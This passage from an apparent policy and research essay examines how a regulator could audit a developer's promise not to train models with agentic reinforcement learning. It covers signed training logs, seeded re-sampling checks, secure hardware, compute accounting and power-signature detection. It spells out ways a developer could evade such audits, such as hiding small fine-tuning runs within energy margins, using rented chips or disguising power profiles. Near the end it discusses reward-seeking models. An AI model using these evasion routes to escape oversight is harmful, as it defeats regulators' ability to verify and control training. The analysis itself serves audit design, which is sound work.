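- the exact tokens of each trajectory, with a mark to separate what the model wrote from what it received
- the hash of the checkpoint that wrote the attempt
- the random seed, the sampling settings and the version of the software that generated the text
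- the score, and the version of the scoring program
- the attempts that the developer threw out, and the reason
- the full training state before and after the update, or enough saved states to reconstruct it
- the hash of the previous record

The log's text would take up little space. If 4 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the log would hold 20 billion tokens, or about 80 gigabytes at four bytes each. One checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting the optimiser's state. The developer would therefore save full states only at intervals, perhaps every 50 updates, and the auditor would replay training from the nearest earlier one.

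### Testing one update

Suppose the auditor draws update 1,204 after the company has sealed the log. The auditor restores the training state from just before that update, checks the hash and reads the trajectories, counting the turns in each. One group has eight attempts at a question about the product of a chemical reaction, and three are marked correct. The average score b is 3/8, or 0.375. In the simple RL formula, R − b is 0.625 for each correct attempt and −0.375 for each wrong one.

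The auditor runs the scoring program on the eight answers to confirm their marks. The auditor then computes the update from the stored tokens of the whole batch, applies it and compares the resulting weights with those in the log. If the company had also trained on forty-step attempts and left them out of the records, the weights should not match.

This test does not require the model to write anything, so it takes much less computing than the original update. In Jaghouar and colleagues' system, the machines that wrote attempts did most of the computing. But the test shows only that the logged text produces the logged change, not that the model wrote the text, so specially constructed questions and answers could pass.

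### Testing one batch of trajectories

Karvonen and colleagues offer a way to close that gap. They designed it to check whether a company serving a model to customers really runs the model it advertises, but an auditor could apply it to a log. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to the model's score for every possible token and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + τgᵢ.

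Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, τ is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice should be) and gᵢ is a random number that depends on the seed. An auditor with the checkpoint and the seed can recompute all of these. The whole trajectory goes through the model in one pass, which is faster than writing it token by token. At each position the model wrote, the auditor compares the total for v, the token that the auditor's copy would choose, with the total for c, the token in the log:

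δ = (ℓᵥ + τgᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + τg꜀).

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and the mismatches were usually near ties. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest. Text that somebody else wrote, or constructed to move the weights, should produce far more and far larger mismatches.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. It needed no more than 300 tokens to detect that a model's weights had been compressed to four bits each. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and a slight change in sampling temperature was hard to detect in the largest model when the honest runs came from different kinds of chip. Telling one RL checkpoint from the next may be harder still, because a single update changes the weights very little.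 An auditor can tolerate this, since they mainly need to check that the model wrote the text at roughly the claimed stage of training.

The company must not choose the seeds, because it could then try many until the model wrote something convenient. The rule could derive each seed from the hash of the previous record. Jaghouar and colleagues took a similar precaution with tasks by using a fixed formula to pick each volunteer's questions, so nobody could submit only easy ones.

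Their project also shows that a developer can check attempts during a real RL run. Volunteers' machines wrote the attempts and stored a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using a method called *TOPLOC* (2025), which slowed text generation by about 1%. A trusted machine then recomputed the activity and compared it with the fingerprint. This check assumed that the trainer was honest and that the volunteers' machines might not be reliable. An auditor can't assume the trainer is honest, so they also have to test the updates.

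Fingerprints alone would not be enough even for the attempts. A company could take a trajectory from another model, run it through its own model and record a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also looked for tokens that their model would have been unlikely to choose. Researchers disagree about how sensitive the fingerprints are. The TOPLOC paper reports perfect detection of changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, but Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold missed changes in precision.

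To defeat both the update test and the seeded test, a forger would need innocent text that the checkpoint would have written from the assigned seed and that would also earn the recorded scores and produce the recorded change in weights. Finding such text looks very hard, though this argument is not a proof. A full cryptographic proof is out of reach for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days.

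The seeded test can also check whether the model on sale is the audited checkpoint. The regulator could send the chemists' model ordinary questions with the temperature at zero, then compare its answers with those from the audited weights. A company that passed the audit with one model and sold another would risk discovery at any time.

### Records that somebody else makes

A company would find it harder to falsify its records if somebody else made them during training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues built a small platform that does this (*AIBoMGen*, 2026). A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model in an isolated environment. It then hashes the inputs, the settings and the results, and signs a list of them called an AI bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can check that nobody has changed the list or the files since.

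Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could interfere with the records. This rules out RL runs with their own environments, which would need custom code. So far the platform supports only simple classification and regression tasks. It also does not yet link the lists from successive training stages, and an auditor would need those links to follow a model from its first weights to its release.

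Secure hardware might allow more freedom. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter, and then sign a record of what ran there. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two systems that use such areas: Atlas, which records training steps in a permanent ledger, and Laminator, which certifies properties of a model and its training. They also describe AICert, which instead uses a security module that measures the software a machine starts up with. AICert ties the settings and the hashes of the data to the final weights. It supports fine-tuning only inside a ready-made software package, and gives only a coarse picture of what happens during the run.

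Receipts like these could in principle show whether a developer used RL. If the receipt contains the hash of the training program, an auditor can match the hash to the source code and see whether the program scores the model's own attempts or only reads fixed examples. Knowing whether the developer used RL would not be enough to check the commitment, because the same RL program can train a model on single answers or on forty-step tasks. The receipt would also have to cover the environments, their tools and their turn limits.

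Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the sealed areas of processors. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, and therefore wants inspectors to check for damage as well. Receipts also cover only the machines that issue them. The chemists' company could run an agentic training stage on other computers and bring back the weights, and the only sign of this for the auditor would be a jump in the chain.

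## Using compute accounts to look for undisclosed training

A company that trains a model without disclosing it still has to run chips somewhere. An auditor can use compute accounting to look for that use without relying on the company's training files. They work out how much computing the company's chips could have done over a period, subtract what the declared work needed, and ask the company to explain the remainder.

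Suppose the chemists' company ran 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and declares training that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data. The auditor therefore has to estimate the chips' utilisation, which is the share of that maximum they achieved. The declared work then accounts for

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × utilisation).

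At 40% utilisation this comes to 20.8 million chip-hours, so the company has 3.2 million left to explain. It may have used them to answer customers' questions or on runs that failed. But a small error in the utilisation estimate can change the unexplained total by millions of chip-hours. If the true utilisation was 35%, only 0.2 million are left over, and if it was 45%, 5.5 million are.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises auditors to assume high utilisation, because otherwise a developer could hide work by running its chips more efficiently than expected. But under this assumption, an honest developer with inefficient software would have chip-hours it could not explain. The paper therefore suggests assuming a level that developers can reach in practice, and helping the developer reach it.

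### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues wrote about agreements between states, but their framework also suits a regulator and a company. They divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, the auditor must confirm that the developer did the work it describes and that the work followed the rules. For undeclared uses, the auditor must confirm that the known data centres ran no other large jobs and that the developer has no hidden data centres.

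Auditors can check the declared uses of compute by inspecting environments, data and training records. They can use compute accounting to look for undeclared work in known data centres, and tracking chips from manufacture to disposal would help them find hidden data centres. The audit is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer can hide a violation by defeating any one of them.

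Baker and colleagues propose three layers of technical evidence, alongside others that rely on people, such as whistleblowers and interviews. This is roughly how they saw the technical layers in 2025:

| Layer | What it would record | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions on the chip | The code, data and models that each chip ran | Security features on some AI chips | Features that withstand a hostile owner, and a way to ensure the records are complete |
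| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Partial access to the traffic | Access to all the traffic, and a method for comparing it with declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, heat or electromagnetic emissions | Ordinary electricity meters | Tamper-proof enclosures, secure computers for the analysis, and good estimates of what each job should consume |

The chip functions would reveal the most. The sealed areas described earlier can sign records, and they could also let an auditor test a secret model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features on current chips would stop a determined owner. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Developers might have to replace insecure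 chips, and replacing 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps could work with existing chips, but recording everything would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary parts, some of which come in the same package as the AI chip. Taps also reveal little if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. These processors could combine their records to certify how much computing went into a model, or which training techniques the developer used, without exposing the details. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to check only simpler rules. To verify the commitment with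 this design, someone would also have to write software that could distinguish a forty-step attempt at a task from a long answer.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation takes energy, so a meter that the owner cannot alter should limit how much computing the owner can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is. They divided the energy a machine uses into three parts:

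E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E₀.

C_d is the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones. The two values of r are the average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead, such as the energy a chip uses when idle. The auditor knows E and C_d but has to estimate everything else.

The energy per operation varies more than one might expect. On an NVIDIA A100 chip working with 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A developer could run the declared work on numbers that take little energy, let the auditor assume it used expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most the energy total allows is

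C_h ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_d + ΔE₀] ÷ r_h,

where r_high and r_low are the ends of the range for declared work and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. If declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty about its energy leaves room for hidden work equal to 90% of capacity, and the overhead leaves room for another 26%. The total of 116% can exceed the whole chip because Kimpson and colleagues measured capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip's rated speed for 8-bit operations is twice as high.

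This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the developer. In tests of matched pairs of honest and cheating jobs, the cheating jobs hid up to 41% of capacity while using the same energy as the honest ones.

An auditor who also reran the declared work on trusted chips could reduce the worst case to 34%. Assuming that the hidden work resembled ordinary language-model computing would reduce it to 7.1%, and ruling out the low overhead of a cold chip would reduce it to 5.9%. But the auditor would need to know the chip's clock speed to reach any of these figures, and nobody can yet measure that in a way the owner couldn't falsify. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the worst case close to 100%. The measurements also came from single chips, using their built-in energy counters. A meter for a whole data centre would have to allow for cooling and power conversion, which would widen its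 margin.

### Two and a half hours on one chip

In one published experiment, a 72-billion-parameter model needed about 8.4 million tokens of agent examples to match the best result its base model reached with about 400 million. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards and calculate the changes to its weights. The 8.4 million tokens therefore needed about

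6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (8.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 2.5 hours. The model would not fit on one chip during training, but 32 chips could do the work in about five minutes. The work would take less than a ten-millionth of the compute used in a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Those 2.5 chip-hours would have to stand out among the 24 million in the company's account. Even if the 5.9% margin applied to the entire data centre, it would cover 1.4 million chip-hours, enough to repeat the training more than half a million times. Variation due to weather alone would be enough to hide the training. Baker and colleagues note that throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. A 1% variation in the company's total would be 240,000 chip-hours.

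Ordinary engineering choices add larger errors. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. If the company repeated every forward calculation once, its chips would do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The auditor would see a third more computation than expected from the sizes of the model and its training data, even though the company had not trained on anything extra.

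Larger violations can also go unnoticed. Training on the full 400 million tokens would take one chip five days. Adding 10 billion tokens of trajectories during mid-training, as in the earlier example of a percentage limit, would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations for a model with 200 billion parameters, or 0.04% of the company's declared total.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their methods are for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They consider a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data within scope, but a rule covering 100% may not be, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. Shavit likewise excludes the fine-tuning of existing models from his proposed system of chip inspections. The commitment covers all of a model's training, at least for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), so even an account that balanced as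 closely as is realistic would not show that the company had kept it.

Rented chips would not appear in the account, so the auditor's best chance of finding a violation this small is still in the training records.

### How large an agentic RL run would be

RL can use far more compute than imitation because the model has to generate every attempt before learning from it. Agentic attempts are long, and chips may sit idle while a sandbox runs a command. Even in INTELLECT-2, which trained a model only to reason, generating the attempts took most of the compute.

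Suppose the chemists' company secretly had its 200-billion-parameter model make 20 million attempts at agentic tasks, averaging 50,000 tokens each, for a total of a trillion tokens. Generating them would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, and training on them another 1.2 × 10²⁴. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for training, the whole stage would take about 1.9 million chip-hours, or 8% of the company's total. The sandboxes would also need many ordinary servers. An auditor might notice this with the 5.9% margin but would not with the 34% margin.

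Many useful agentic training stages are much smaller. A 68-update stage that improved Amazon's Rufus-Air model on tool-use tests took about 209,000 attempts. With the example's attempt length and model size, that many attempts would need only about 20,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the company's total. Compute accounting can help rule out a very large programme of agentic RL, but not a smaller one that would still make a measurable difference.

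### Recognising training from its power use

An auditor might do better to look at how power use changes over time. During large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, often about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer customers' questions handle requests of different lengths and have no shared rhythm. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the synchronised peaks of training leave only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference, the ordinary running of a trained model. A site that switched its chips from serving customers to training would therefore run much closer to its power limit.

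In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

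Readings from the chip's own sensors can work about as well. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work, using nine of these readings taken once a second. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. An owner who controls the software could also falsify the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents this.

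*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter on the main supply of a whole data centre. The method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise tested varied the amount of work between updates. It kept 13% of runs hidden for a full day, but in a small experiment, training with it took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

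These methods are less useful against the chemists' company because it openly trains models. Finding that its chips are training would not prove that the training is forbidden, and Kimpson and colleagues say their method cannot tell permitted training from forbidden training. In their simulation, they also treat several small training and fine-tuning runs as normal background, so five minutes of secret fine-tuning on 32 chips would probably go undetected.

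The methods could still help with chips that the company says it uses only to serve customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an inspector first check the code on some chips and record their power use while they do approved work. Later, the inspector would only need to watch for departures from that pattern. The paper also discusses limiting fast communication to small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time. This would obstruct a large training run, but 128 chips are more than enough for the fine-tuning calculated above.

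None of the three detection studies tested RL as a separate category. An RL run would probably alternate long periods of inference, in which the model attempts tasks, with short periods of training. That resembles one of the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested, which mixed real training steps with decoy inference. Software trained on their other disguises still caught this one at least 99% of the time. But a developer can generate the attempts on one set of chips and update the weights on another, as in the INTELLECT-2 run. The chips generating attempts might then look just like chips serving customers.

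Telling agentic RL from reasoning RL would be harder still, since both involve generating text and then updating the weights. Pauses while the model waits for tools might reveal agentic training, although a busy developer would use that time to run other attempts. A network tap between the model and its sandboxes seems more promising. Even if the auditor cannot read the messages, forty alternating commands and replies should look different from one finished program sent for scoring. Someone would need to test this on real traffic, including traffic from customers using the model as an agent.

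### What developers have to report

Compute accounting would be easier if developers already had to report their computing in detail. From October 2023, a US executive order required them to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded it in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The Act's introductory text says that this total covers methods meant to improve a model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That should include RL, although the text does not name it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and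 RL.

Counting these stages makes it harder for a developer to stay below a threshold by moving work out of pretraining, but an auditor still cannot determine from the total how much of the work was agentic. The auditor would have specific claims to compare with chip-hours and stored trajectories if the developer reported each stage separately, including the compute used to generate attempts and the number of attempts that used tools. Even then, the smallest violations would not be visible in the figures. A developer that reported 3 × 10²⁵ operations would report the same number after adding the 3.6 × 10¹⁸ needed for those 8.4 million tokens.

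## How far reasoning training alone produces an agent

The chemists' company could have complete and true records, pass every check so far, and still be selling an agent. Its model might finish a thirty-step task when the regulator gives it a command line. If reasoning training also makes a model better at acting, the regulator can't conclude from a clean training record that the model is not an agent, or from the model's competence as an agent that the company broke its promise.

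How serious this problem is depends on how much ability carries over from reasoning training to agentic tasks. If only a little does, the training record is still a fair guide to what the model can do, but if most of it does, a developer can keep the commitment and still produce much of the agentic ability it was meant to prevent. The best evidence comes from developers who were trying to build better agents and had no particular reason to keep agentic data out of their comparisons.

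### A hundred examples instead of five thousand

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers first trained it to repair software through a fixed pipeline, then measured how quickly it could learn to do the same work as an agent.

In the pipeline, a program gives the model a bug report and a list of files, and prompts it to identify which files need changing. The program then gives the model the contents of those files and prompts it for an edit. In a second role, the model writes a test that should fail on the faulty code and pass once the bug is fixed. The model answers each request once, and the program determines what happens next.

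The team started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open base model, and trained it in three stages. Mid-training used about 150 billion tokens, largely code changes from GitHub. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, to answer the pipeline's requests, then trained the new model to imitate its reasoning. Finally, the team used RL to train the model only on writing edits and tests. An edit scored 1 if the repaired code passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The model never saw the test results during an attempt, so this RL was not agentic under the working rule.

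To find out what each stage had contributed, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base model and the three checkpoints that followed it on agent trajectories, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced while repairing artificial bugs. The training sets ranged from 100 to 5,016 trajectories, and the team also tested each checkpoint with no agent examples and after a single update. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. This time the model had to explore the code, edit it, run tests and decide for itself when it had finished.

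With all 5,016 examples, the final model fixed 48.6% of the issues in a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0%. The paper lists GPT-5 at 74.9%, so this was not an outstanding agent even in 2025. It had learned very quickly, though. After about 2²³ tokens of agent examples, or 100 trajectories, it matched the best score that the base model reached with any amount. The base model had needed the full set, about 1.5 × 2²⁸ tokens. The ratio is

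(1.5 × 2²⁸) / 2²³ = 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48.

At that level of performance, the earlier training had cut the amount of further training needed to turn the model into a competent agent by a factor of 48, to 8.4 million tokens. One chip could process that many in about two and a half hours. A customer with the weights would need to do only this remaining training, because the developer would already have done the rest.

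### Agentic text under the name "Agentless"

Yang and colleagues call their recipe "Agentless training", after the type of pipeline they used, but the mid-training data included simulated agents. An auditor who took the name literally would therefore make a serious mistake. About 20 billion tokens of the data were synthetic. Half were reasoning about which files to change, and half were trajectories in which a chat model searched and opened files with imitation tools that couldn't run code. The team extended these trajectories with real developers' changes, rewritten as tool calls. They also made the agent open irrelevant files and inserted remarks in which it realised that those files needed no changes.

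The team repeated the synthetic text four times during training, so the simulated agents made up about

(4 × 10 billion) / 150 billion ≈ 27%

of the mid-training tokens. Another 20 billion tokens recorded the successive changes that human developers had made to their programs, each with a message explaining it. These records resemble an agent's alternation of thought and action, although the computer's replies are missing.

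The chemists' company could not have followed this recipe and kept the commitment, so the 48-fold reduction doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training alone. Comparing the mid-trained model with its successors is more informative, because the later fine-tuning and RL contained nothing agentic. With no agent examples, and after a single update, the mid-trained model did worse than its successors. By 200 examples it had roughly caught up, although the final model kept a lead in nearly every setting.

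Most of the gain in learning speed seems to come from mid-training. Yang and colleagues did not repeat that stage without the simulated agents, so their results can't separate the effect of the simulated agents from that of the 50 billion tokens of ordinary code changes.

RL also seems to have done some harm, because with no agent examples the final model was a worse agent than the checkpoint from just before RL. Yang and colleagues suspect that RL had fitted it too closely to the pipeline's format. Reasoning RL could therefore make a model a worse agent at first but help it learn faster.

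### Reasoning without tools at Yandex

Yandex found that reasoning data alone did not prepare a model well for agentic fine-tuning. In early experiments on its AliceAI model, the company trained a checkpoint on difficult standalone problems without any tool-use data. It then gave this checkpoint and an open Qwen base model the same agentic fine-tuning. The AliceAI checkpoint did substantially worse on most agentic tests. Adding tool-use trajectories to the pretraining data closed much of the gap, and on some tasks AliceAI then matched or beat the Qwen model. Pretraining on agentic data also made later RL more stable and improved its results.

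This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may sound. The Qwen model differs from Yandex's in size and training data, and its developer may have trained it on trajectories too, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. The comparison of training with and without tool-use data is better controlled, but it measures what the trajectories add. Yandex gives no scores for either comparison.

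It does give scores from before and after the final stage of pretraining, with the same fine-tuning applied to both checkpoints. These are the single-attempt results:

| Test | Kind of task | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| VitaBench | Dealing with users and services | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Planning trips | 15.8% | 20.8% |
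| Tau2 | Dealing with users and services | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Planning purchases | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Yandex's final stage, which it calls its "reasoning" stage, also contained the company's tool-use trajectories. The 23.2-point rise in software repair in the table therefore measures the effect of the whole mixture, not of reasoning alone.

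Yandex also tested some of the agentic data separately. Its software-engineering examples, which combined trajectories with single-step exercises, raised the score on a software evaluation by 3 points. Search trajectories raised a search test by about 3. Subtracting 3 from 23.2 does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because Yandex does not describe the experiments as having the same settings, and the final stage also contained billions of tokens of trajectories from simulated databases. Reasoning probably contributed a fair part. Over the same stage, the share of problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 96.7%, and some of that improvement very likely helped it find bugs.

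A model that had not yet been through the final stage solved 31.0% of the software issues after agentic fine-tuning. General pretraining on code and web text therefore gives a model some of the ability it needs to act as an agent, whatever the developer adds later.

### Skills

The chemists' regulator has reason to care about three things a model might carry over from reasoning to acting: skill at the parts of a task, such as finding a faulty file or writing a correct edit; persistence, the ability to keep making progress over many steps; and goal-seeking, which Bengio and colleagues call goal-directedness. A model could gain much skill without becoming any more inclined to pursue goals.

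The Kimi-Dev experiment allows a rough estimate of how much skill mattered. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on all 5,016 trajectories, then ran each one three times on the 500 issues, for 1,500 attempts per model. In each attempt, they identified the point where the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet rerun the tests. The agent built on the base model had a correct fix at that point in 484 attempts and at the end in 578, a gain of 94. The agent built on the final model went from 605 to 718, a gain of 113.

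The final model therefore finished 140 successes ahead, of which 121 came from better first fixes and 19 from what the agent did afterwards. The split is approximate because another language model identified the stages, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from skill at the work itself.

Results from the early reasoning models are harder to interpret. In the same type of pipeline, the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 fixed 49.2% of the issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 50.8%, each with 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests per issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49.0% when it worked as an agent and chose its own steps, but Yang and colleagues list no agent score for R1. DeepSeek-R1's pipeline result shows that a model trained mainly to reason had many of the skills a software agent needs, but a program chose the steps.

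Kimi-Dev also moved between two ways of doing the same job. Practice at reaction mechanisms would presumably help less with booking meetings, because the two tasks share fewer parts. Even a small change of task can break a skill learned through RL. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model short programs that turn one string of digits into another, and the model had to find two inputs that produced a given output. It learned to work backwards through the program and reached about 90% accuracy on programs it had not seen in training.

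Pang and Wang then made the puzzles harder. They asked for more answers, lengthened the output or used programs that changed the length of the string. On three of the four harder sets, the model worked backwards in fewer than 50% of attempts, down from 85%, and guessed whole strings instead. Its accuracy on the length-changing programs fell to 6%. The same model still worked backwards on the familiar puzzles, so it had not lost the skill.

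Changing the training mixture repaired much of the damage. When half of the training puzzles had exactly one answer, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy improved greatly. The added puzzles resembled the tests less than the original puzzles did, so similarity to the tests can't explain the improvement. Pang and Wang think puzzles with one answer made working backwards more reliable, which encouraged the model to do it.

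These were string puzzles, not agent tasks, but the results suggest that two companies with equally clean inventories could get very different amounts of transfer. The difference may depend on which methods their reasoning tasks reward, and an auditor cannot determine that from the turn limits.

### Persistence

Long reasoning gives a model practice at correcting its own mistakes, which an agent also has to do. Yandex found that keeping only mathematical solutions shorter than 8,000 tokens substantially reduced performance, so it trained on the longer ones. Selecting solutions in which the model had backtracked added little once the solutions were long, because long solutions tended to contain backtracking anyway. During Kimi-Dev's RL, answers grew steadily longer as scores rose, and the longer answers contained more self-correction.

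Yang and colleagues suspected that these habits would carry over to long tasks. They limited how many turns each fine-tuned agent could take and counted the issues that it solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Starting model | What the latest stage had added | Agentic text in that stage | Where extra turns stopped helping much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | General pretraining | Unknown | About 50 turns |
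| After mid-training | Code changes and synthetic text | Yes | About 60 turns |
| After supervised fine-tuning | R1's reasoning in the pipeline | No | About 70 turns |
| After RL | Practice at single-turn edits and tests | No | Still improving beyond 70 turns |

The improvement after mid-training is the experiment's best evidence that persistence can transfer, because the model received no agentic training between the second row and the last. But every model in the table had learned from 5,016 trajectories before the test. The results therefore show that reasoning training helped the models use agentic training, but not how long they would have kept going without agentic training.

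Turn counts also mix persistence with skill, since a model that can fix harder bugs benefits more from extra turns. Another measure is the share of early failures that each agent later turned into successes. The base model's agent had 1,016 attempts without a correct fix at the first cutoff and later gained 94 correct fixes (9.3%). The final model's agent had 895 such attempts and gained 113 (12.6%). The final model's agent therefore recovered more often, even though the bugs it had missed were probably harder on average. Some of that recovery may reflect better test-writing, which Yang and colleagues did not separate from persistence.

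Long output alone is a poor sign of the persistence an agent needs. Most of the failures that Pang and Wang saw on the harder puzzles were loops in which the model kept trying digits until it ran out of tokens. An agent that did this would use up its turns without finishing the task.

### How a score can strengthen a habit it never mentions

No one has to reward persistence directly for RL to increase it. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the reason. If z is 1 for an attempt that shows a habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and f is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt, then

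change in the habit's share = Σ π f z − Σ π z = Cov(f, z),

where the sums run over all possible attempts and π is the probability of each before the update. The last step works because f must average 1 for the probabilities still to add up to 1. The habit becomes more common whenever attempts that show it grow faster than average, whatever the reason for their growth.

For example, a model might check its answer in half of its attempts at mathematics problems, and be right 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. If an update multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average score, checking becomes 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as common, rising from 50% of attempts to 60%, even though the program scores only the final answers.

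*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes simulations of this effect in which the reward depended on the hidden quality of each action and not on a separate trait. RL still made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. Reasoning RL could spread a habit of checking and retrying in the same way. However, the equation describes attempts at the training tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the habit appears when the model has tools.

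A habit also has to be common enough to spread. If the model in the example had checked only 0.1% of its answers, the same update would have raised that to 0.15%. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar limit in a small game where a key usually works, but the agent sometimes has to give up on it and switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the agent's earlier training data, 9 out of 10 runs with one set of RL settings learned to switch, and RL closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When switches were rarer, RL strengthened the old habit of sticking with the key and left the agent worse than before.

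In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during RL, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned something general about when to give up on a failing method. A toy game can't show that a frontier model would do the same after mathematics training. But if it would, the troubleshooting threads and stray agent logs in web text could matter more than their small share of the text suggests, because they give later RL something to strengthen. That is a reason to measure those logs even if the commitment allows a small share of them.

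### Goal-seeking

There is least evidence that reasoning training alone produces goal-seeking, the part of agency that worries Bengio most. The goal usually suggested is the model's own reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a reward-seeker as a system that chooses actions because they lead to a higher reward in the current training episode, and warns that real models are unlikely to have such clear-cut motivations. A model could develop this motivation without tools, by training only on single-turn chemistry questions.

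*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. Van der Weij and colleagues, who come from four organisations, aim to bring measurements to a debate that now rests mostly on qualitative arguments.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post about a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

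A hypothetical training run shows why variety could have this effect. The run has 10,000 updates, divided equally among its environments, and any strategy needs about 1,000 updates' worth of successful use to become dominant. With 5 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 2,000 updates, which is enough. With 100 environments, it gets 100, which is too few. A strategy that works in every environment gets all 10,000 in both cases.

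This reasoning also applies to environments that are not agentic. Training on a hundred kinds of single-turn problem favours general strategies over narrow tricks. But general strategies include checking answers and breaking problems into parts, as well as reward-seeking. The arithmetic shows only which strategies gain an advantage as training becomes more varied, not whether reward-seeking will appear or beat more ordinary ways of doing well.

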